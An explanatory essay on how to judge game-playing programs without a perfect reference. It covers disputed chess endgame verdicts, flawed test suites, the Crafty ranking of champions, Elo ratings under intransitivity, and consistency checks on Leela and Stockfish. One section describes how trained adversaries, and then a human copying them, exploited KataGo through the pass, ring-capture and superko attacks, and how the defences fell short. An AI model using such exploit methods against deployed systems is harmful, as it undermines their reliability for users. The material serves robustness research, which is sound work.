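In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed that in the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight, the side with the knight could draw by setting up a fortress, a defensive formation that the attacker can't break. In 1981, the grandmaster Jonathan Speelman still listed the position as unresolved but "probably a draw". Next Chess Move's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a note on a change to the Stockfish engine, reports that the bishops generally win, although they may need up to 66 moves. They win against the supposed fortress in 45 moves. They first force the defender out of one corner, which takes several moves, and then have to play precisely to stop the same formation from appearing in another.

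The longest of these wins are still draws under the fifty-move rule. FIDE allowed 75 moves for this ending in 1988 but went back to 50 in 1992. The 45-move win is short enough to count under either limit.

An evaluator who trusted the old verdict would have penalized a learner for exchanging pieces from a won position into this ending, even though the ending was still a win. In the ending itself, the evaluator would have missed mistakes that gave up the win for the side with the bishops, because the position was already labelled a draw.

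Players also thought queen and bishop against two rooks was a draw until tablebases proved that the queen and bishop win. This made almost all the composed puzzles based on the old theory unsound.

Errors of this kind have appeared in tests. Chess Mail's *Knight versus Bishop* discusses a 1913 study by F. Hey, who claimed that White, moving first, wins. A 1988 book of test positions by August Livshits and Speelman repeated the claim and gave a knight move to e6 as the solution. Yuri Averbakh's analysis shows that Black can draw, and the tablebase confirms it. The book therefore gives readers credit for the knight move but not for any other move that draws.

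Even a tablebase is correct only under the assumptions used to build it. Erik Pogosyants composed a study in which White gives checkmate by castling. The tables include another winning first move that he had missed, but not his own solution, because they exclude castling.

### A test solution that engines outgrew

When a position has too many pieces for a tablebase, a stronger engine can cast considerable doubt on an accepted answer but can't disprove it. In 1994, eleven difficult positions collected by Pierre Nolot began to circulate among chess programmers. Chess Programming Wiki's *The Nolot Suite* lists the accepted solutions; in the ninth position, White moves a knight from f3 to g5. The programmer Bruce Moreland thought no one had ever found this move, and counted the position among three that remained unsolved, "if they aren't actually broken".

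By 2021, engines had made the second explanation more likely. Lejeune, in *Nolot Position #8. No win?*, quotes another forum user's remark that Stockfish now solved every position instantly except "buggy 9". In March 2025, Corbit, in *Nolot5 the worst test position*, published the result of an hour's search by Leela Chess Zero. Its four highest-rated moves were:

| White's move | Evaluation in pawns |
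|---|---|
| Knight takes the pawn on h6 | +5.79 |
| Knight from g4 to f6 | +4.74 |
| Bishop takes the pawn on h6 | +4.11 |
| Knight from f3 to g5 (accepted solution) | +1.57 |

These evaluations are not proofs, but they are more credible because Stockfish and Leela search in very different ways and both reject the accepted move. That move may well win too, in which case neither it nor the capture on h6 is a mistake in terms of game value. The test still accepts only one move, so a program that prefers the stronger capture fails.

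Corbit concludes that one of the eleven solutions is wrong, which makes q about 0.91. By the formula for disagreements, a program that solves half of such positions is right in only 8% of its disagreements with the answer key, while one that solves 99% is right in 90%. A program's failure on the ninth position in 1994 was therefore weak evidence that the key was wrong, and Moreland could only raise the possibility. If a modern engine solves the other ten positions immediately and fails on the ninth, that is strong evidence of an error in the key.

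Other test suites have similar defects. Corbit mentions position 230 of WAC, a well-known tactical suite, where the accepted solution, a rook sacrifice, turned out only to draw.

### The dispute over Crafty's ranking of champions

In 2006, Guid and Bratko used the chess engine Crafty to rank the world champions by their average loss per move in title matches. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first. Crafty's rating was about 2620, lower than that of many of the players it was evaluating, and the ranking led to an argument about whether an engine can rank players stronger than itself.

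In *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006), Søren Riis, who later worked on Nim, objected that the method measured how closely a champion played like Crafty. Crafty would come top of any such list, because its moves would be compared with its own. Riis expected the method to rank engines stronger than Crafty roughly in reverse order of strength, because the stronger an engine is, the less it plays like Crafty.

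Riis gave two examples of good moves that Crafty underrated. It counted Bobby Fischer's rook capture against Bent Larsen as an error of 0.41 pawns, although according to Riis it was the only clearly winning move. It counted Garry Kasparov's crushing bishop move against Nigel Short as an error of more than two pawns and didn't rank it among the top twenty moves. Neither game came from a title match, so these moves didn't affect the ranking, but similar ones may have.

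Another reader calculated that Kasparov's average loss of 0.129 pawns per move, if taken literally, would mean that Crafty would gain a pawn on him about every eight moves on average, which is absurd for a much weaker player. Guid and Bratko later replied that the scores measure only the difference from the computer's choices. That is fair, but it means that part of each champion's "loss" is Crafty's error.

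They first replied to the main objection with the formula, applied to three players and a reference that is right 70% of the time. This shows that a judge need not be stronger than the players. It doesn't address Riis's complaint that some champions shared more of Crafty's preferences than others, because the formula assumes independent errors. It fails even for Crafty itself, which would score 49.9% by the calculation but 100% in practice.

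Riis's own prediction, that Crafty would rank stronger engines in reverse, also has a gap. If their errors were independent of Crafty's, they would all score below Crafty but in the right order. The order would reverse only if the weaker of these engines shared more of Crafty's mistakes. That is plausible for engines of similar design, but Riis gave no measurements.

### What varying the search depth established

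Guid and Bratko, working with Aritz Pérez, then tested the ranking by repeating the analysis with Crafty searching to every depth from 2 to 12, counting each side's moves separately. Ken Thompson had found in an early experiment that one extra move of depth added more than 200 rating points, so Crafty is a far weaker judge at depth 2 than at depth 12. If both depths give the same ranking, a judge somewhat stronger than Crafty at depth 12 would probably give it too.

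Crafty's judgements of individual positions changed a great deal with search depth. In a 1961 title game against Mikhail Botvinnik, Mikhail Tal moved a knight to c7 and went on to win. Crafty chose other moves at every depth from 2 to 11, then Tal's move at depth 12. In a separate study, Guid and Bratko looked at 18,038 positions in which Crafty rated White as level or less than a pawn ahead. Going from depth 11 to depth 12 still changed its choice of move in 23% of them.

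The averages were much steadier. Capablanca and Vladimir Kramnik stayed at the top and Max Euwe and Wilhelm Steinitz at the bottom, even when Crafty searched only two or three moves ahead. The champions in between changed rank, so Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) drew conclusions only about players with clearly different scores.

To check for luck, they drew 100 random sets of 500 positions for each player, and Capablanca had the best average score in 96 of them. The check is weaker for players with few title games, such as Fischer. He had only about 600 positions, so any two of his sets overlapped heavily. Their average scores would vary only about 40% as much as those from fresh samples of 500.

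Bias is a more serious limitation. A judge that overstates everyone's losses by the same amount still ranks them correctly. But suppose an attacking player really loses 0.10 pawns per move and a quiet player 0.13, and the judge overstates the attacker's loss by 0.10 and the quiet player's by 0.02. The measured losses are then 0.20 and 0.15, so the quiet player is wrongly ranked higher. Guid and Bratko found that Crafty's bias was nearly equal for all the champions, but they had no true scores to compare with, so they used Crafty's own scores at depth 12. Their check could reveal a bias that disappeared with deeper search, but not one that Crafty had at every depth. If Crafty always undervalued a certain kind of attack, all eleven rankings would have the same fault.

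Repeating the analysis with other engines is a better test, because they evaluate positions differently. Guid and Bratko, in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, describe later analyses with three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. All three ranked Capablanca ahead of Euwe and Euwe ahead of Steinitz at every depth. This makes it unlikely that Capablanca came first merely because he played like Crafty.

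When Rybka 3 analysed all the champions, Kasparov overtook Anatoly Karpov, whom Crafty had placed higher at every depth, and Fischer's score improved markedly. Riis had named Kasparov and Fischer as champions whose play Crafty could not assess properly. His objection therefore seems to have been right about some players in the middle of the table but wrong about those at the top and bottom. Guid and Bratko accept that an engine's style may affect the rankings to a limited extent.

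None of these checks establishes that a low average loss means greater strength. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* notes that quiet players tend to score better on this measure than players who seek complications to trouble their opponents. Guid and Bratko say that Capablanca's result should be interpreted with his preference for simple positions in mind. Riis argues that even a perfect judge couldn't settle the question, because game value doesn't show which drawing moves are hardest for a human opponent to answer.

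Stronger engines have since removed most of the doubt about the standard used to assess human champions. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) reports that Jean-Marc Alliot used a strong engine on a cluster of 640 processors to analyse more than two million positions from champions' games. It is still unclear what to measure, because players who are sure of winning often choose the simplest move instead of the best one, as Alliot told CNRS News. And a self-taught program that is already the strongest player of its game can't be checked against a stronger one.

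### Uses of an overtaken reference

A reference that a player eventually surpasses is still useful earlier in training. With q = 0.9, a learner that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy raises its agreement from 45% to 72%, an increase too large to mistake for noise. After ten hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was playing a weak corner move, and comparing it with a joseki dictionary would have correctly identified it as a mistake.

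Simple tests can also expose large gaps in an otherwise strong player. A ladder in Go is a sequence of forced moves that can run across the whole board and end in a capture. Ladders are among the first things people learn in Go, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A set of beginners' exercises would have revealed this gap, and the answers would have been reliable because anyone can check them by playing out the sequence.

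A large disagreement is more likely than a small one to be the player's error, but it isn't proof. Crafty's penalty of more than two pawns for Kasparov's bishop move would have put that move high on any list of blunders. An evaluator should therefore treat a disagreement as a reason to check the move with a much longer search or, if few enough pieces are left, a tablebase.

Comparing the player with the reference then saves a lot of work, even if the reference is wrong in most of their disagreements. In the earlier example with a player who is right 99% of the time, all 10 of the player's mistakes are among the 109 disagreements, so the evaluator can skip the other 891 positions. But the evaluator will miss any mistake that the reference shares, because positions where both choose the same losing move are never inspected.

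Settling the disagreements also shows whether the player has overtaken the reference. In the same example, the player is right and the reference wrong in 99 of the 1,000 positions, and the reverse is true in 9. The difference of 90 positions, or 9 percentage points, equals the gap between their accuracies of 99% and 90%. This holds even if their errors are related, because positions where both are right or both are wrong count equally toward both accuracies. But settling the disagreements requires a method more reliable than either of them, and there may not be one for the opening and middle game of an unsolved game.

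## Checks that need no correct answers

An evaluator can show that a player makes mistakes even when there is no more reliable judge and nobody knows the correct move. If the player loses a game it should have won, or evaluates two equivalent positions differently, that is evidence of an error.

### Match results and ratings

Matches and ratings compare players only with one another, so Boige and colleagues' matches against MiniZero couldn't show how far either program was from perfect play. Ratings can measure that distance if one of the players is perfect. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) rates programs on Hex boards small enough for MoHex to play perfectly, and sets MoHex's rating to zero. In chess and full-sized Go, the rating of perfect play is unknown, so ratings can't measure how far a program is from it.

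A match in July 2026 shows how little we can learn about perfect play from a result. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. Shin received a two-stone handicap, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). In the deciding game, Shin had five hours, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. The handicap gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of that game. If the handicap position is in fact a win for Shin with perfect play, he must have made a mistake in the game he lost, but KataGo could have lost the other two without making any.

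### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Suppose that A wins 90% of its games against B, B wins 90% against C, and C wins 90% against A. If every pair plays equally often, all three players score 50% and get the same rating. The ratings then predict an even result in every match, although none of the matches is even. If some pairs play more often than others, the ratings depend on the schedule:

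| Games, A v B | Games, B v C | Games, C v A | A's rating | B's rating | C's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | +257 | 0 | −257 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | −257 | +257 | 0 |

With the second schedule, A's rating lead over C predicts that A will score 95% against C, but A scores 10%. With the third schedule, A drops from first place to last, although nobody's play has changed. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that there is still a single set of values for the ratings to settle around in such cases, but that these values depend on how often each pair plays. Stability is therefore not evidence that the ratings are meaningful.

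Near-copies of a player distort the ratings too, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out. If ten copies of B enter the tournament and every pair plays ten games, the ratings are exactly those in the second row. This matters for self-play, where successive versions of a program are often similar. A new version can gain a high rating by exploiting a weakness that all the earlier ones share.

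*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives the exact condition for Elo ratings to reproduce a set of win rates. Convert each win rate into the rating lead it implies, and the leads must add up to zero around every loop of players:

D(A over B) + D(B over C) + D(C over A) = 0.

In the example, each lead is about 382 points, so the sum is about 1,150.

The condition can fail even when the players have a clear order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The first two results imply Elo leads of 35 and 14 points, which together predict that A will beat C only 57% of the time. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games tend to have a consistent order but leads that don't add up. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes giving each player several extra numbers to represent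 the cyclic part of the results, which improves the predictions.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Some researchers expected cycles to become rare among very strong players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception, found by training opponents specifically to beat KataGo.

The adversary, a program trained to beat KataGo, learned by a method similar to AlphaZero's but played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. In ordinary self-play, the search picks the opponent's moves the same way as the player's. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network for KataGo's turns, so it could find moves that work against KataGo but not necessarily against other players. The adversary could run this network on any position but had no access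 to its parameters. It first played weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, hopeless stones still count unless the opponent has captured them. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory and secured a small corner for itself. When KataGo passed before capturing them, the adversary passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

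They trained another adversary against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. Training it took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. It also beat the original, unprotected KataGo:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary | Minimum share of winnable games that KataGo lost |
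|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 95% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 64% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 44% |

The last column assumes that the players alternated colours and that no game could end in a draw. One colour must then have a winning strategy from the empty board, although nobody knows which. KataGo had that colour in half the games, so a perfect player in its place would have won at least 50%. With 10 million simulations, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo won only 28%. It therefore lost at least 44% of the games that it started with the winning colour (22 of 50 percentage points). The last two rows are less precise because they come from only 50 games each.

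This calculation proves nothing if the adversary wins fewer than half its games, because even a perfect player might lose every game it plays with the losing colour. The evaluator then has to examine the games. In those that KataGo lost, it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often fell sharply only one move before it lost the ring. KataGo must have either misjudged those positions or made a mistake later.

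The adversary is not a strong Go player. It beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary, so the three form a cycle. A rating based only on the adversary's games against KataGo would place it far above every human.

### People can use the attack too

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. *Human games* reports that Pelrine used it to win 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on an online server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another AlphaZero-style Go program, when they searched 100,000 positions per move. Pelrine had defeated KataGo by 2023, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to do so.

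Shin received two stones and won by avoiding fights and securing territory. Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine stones and still won. Wang and colleagues point out that a human professional with a nine-stone advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent. KataGo therefore almost certainly lost to Pelrine from a winning position, while its losses to Shin may not have involved any mistake.

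Other players have since used the attack against several more Go programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new version that used 32 simulations per move. That is good evidence that this adversary would win less than about 6% of such games, but it is not good evidence that the weakness was gone. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing as before, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even with KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move.

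Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested two other defences as well as later versions of this one. In the first, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the second, they replaced KataGo's usual network with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The 27% figure in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*.

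| Defended program | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

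In the "gift" attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and plays as if it could then capture one back. But the superko rule forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. The researchers began training this adversary from an early version of the original adversary, one that had not yet learned to capture rings, which may have helped it find a new attack.

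The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The new adversary that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations. But it had trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, so attacks that used little computing power could still expose mistakes when KataGo searched less.

KataGo had learned to beat the adversaries it met in training without learning a general rule for judging rings, even though the variations look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to defend against. The transformer result makes it unlikely that the old type of network was the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a player that meets only opponents with the same habits may never have to learn how to judge these rings.

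A defence therefore needs testing against an adversary trained to beat it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of network and reduced the original adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. They played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The mixed network handles these attacks better, but they didn't train a new adversary against it, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to beat.

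### Contradictory evaluations

An evaluator can also look for contradictions in a player's evaluations. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, using four rules:

- If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change its value.
- Exchanging the two sides' positions and the player to move doesn't change the value for the player to move.
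- If a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change that player's prospects.
- If a player makes the best move, its prospects don't change either, so Leela's evaluation should stay about the same after the move it recommends.

The last two rules follow from the definition of game value. The researchers had Leela search 400 positions for each evaluation, enough for it to play better than any human. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount, on the usual scale from −1 to +1.

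| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is about 180. The rates for different checks aren't directly comparable. The first check used artificial positions and took the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections, which gave each position more chances to show a large one. The other checks used positions from a database of real games and made one comparison per position.

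A contradiction proves that there is an error, but not where it is. Suppose Leela evaluates a position at +0.7 and its mirror image at +0.1. The two positions have the same true value, V, so

|0.7 − V| + |0.1 − V| ≥ 0.6,

and at least one of the evaluations must be wrong by 0.3 or more. If the position is a win, +0.1 is further from the truth. If it is a draw, +0.7 is. The contradiction doesn't show which.

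Consistency doesn't prove accuracy. A program that evaluated every position at exactly zero would pass all four checks but would be useless for choosing moves. Conversely, an inconsistent evaluation may not affect the choice of move if the best move still ranks first.

### Finding more contradictions

Searching deeper reduces contradictions, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues increased Leela's search from 400 to 3,200 positions, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. They also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines positions, to look for larger contradictions between rotated or reflected boards. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of those the algorithm found. The failure rate in a random sample is therefore a poor guide to how many failures a targeted search can find.

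Stockfish also failed all four checks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later study by Martin and colleagues reproduced similar contradictions in Stockfish with a search ten moves deep, counting each side's moves separately. Stockfish became much more consistent with deeper searches, and for each position the contradictions disappeared beyond a certain depth. This is encouraging, but two matching evaluations could still both be wrong.

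Hu and colleagues tested six language models, whose evaluations were far less accurate than an engine's. Leaving out rotated boards, GPT-5.1 was the most consistent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, as measured by agreement with Stockfish. All six did badly on rotated boards, often calling legal positions illegal instead of evaluating them. An average over only the pairs they evaluated would have hidden most of the failures.

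An evaluator can also compare versions of the same analysis. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that KataGo still considered most of the opening lines it had judged drawn in 2024 to be drawn in the larger 2026 edition, but that its evaluations of some other variations changed a great deal. Where an evaluation changed sharply under the same rules, at least one edition was badly wrong, probably the earlier one. Verdicts that stayed the same could also be wrong, because both editions could share an error.

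### Short proofs

A forced mate, like the one in the Bratko–Kopec test, proves that a position is won even though chess is unsolved. The proof needs only one move for the winner at each turn, but it must cover every legal reply. If each side always has 35 legal moves, a proof of mate in three has at most 35², or 1,225, lines to verify, because the defender moves only twice. Finding the mate by exhaustive search could mean examining 35⁵ lines, or about 52.5 million. A check usually leaves the defender far fewer replies, so longer mates can also have short proofs.

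A proof can show which of two contradictory evaluations is wrong. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because White had a mating attack. If White's attack forces mate against every defence, the later estimate was right and the recommended move loses.

To prove that the move was a mistake, the evaluator must also show that another move would have drawn or won, because Black may already have been lost. Similarly, if a player overlooks a forced mate, the mate proves that the position was won, but the move played may also win, more slowly. To prove that this move was a mistake, the evaluator must show that the opponent can now at least draw, perhaps by forcing stalemate or reaching a drawn tablebase position.

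Short proofs are especially useful in gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. A player with four in a row usually forces the opponent to block, so a long series of such threats may leave the opponent only one sensible reply at each turn. Starpoint, one of the programs that Gomocup (2026) lists for its annual tournament, combines AlphaZero-style search with proof-number search, which concentrates on the positions that seem easiest to prove won or lost. When Starpoint finds a forced win, a tester can check every reply without relying on the program's evaluation of the position.

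### What each check can establish

The four methods can reveal different kinds of error, but none can show that a player makes no mistakes.

| Method | What it can establish | What remains possible if it finds no error |
|---|---|---|
| Matches and ratings | Which player scores better against the opponents tested | Both players share the same weaknesses |
| Trained adversary | A minimum for how badly the player can do | Another adversary would beat it |
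| Consistency checks | At least one of two evaluations is wrong, and by how much at least | The evaluations agree but are wrong |
| Short proofs | The true value of a particular position | The mistake has no proof short enough to find |

The methods work best together. Consistency checks can cover hundreds of thousands of positions, and the evaluator can then look for short proofs in the few with large contradictions. But the checks would miss a weakness like KataGo's if the program misjudged a ring and its mirror image by the same amount. An adversary can find such a weakness without knowing what to look for, because it needs only the result of each game.
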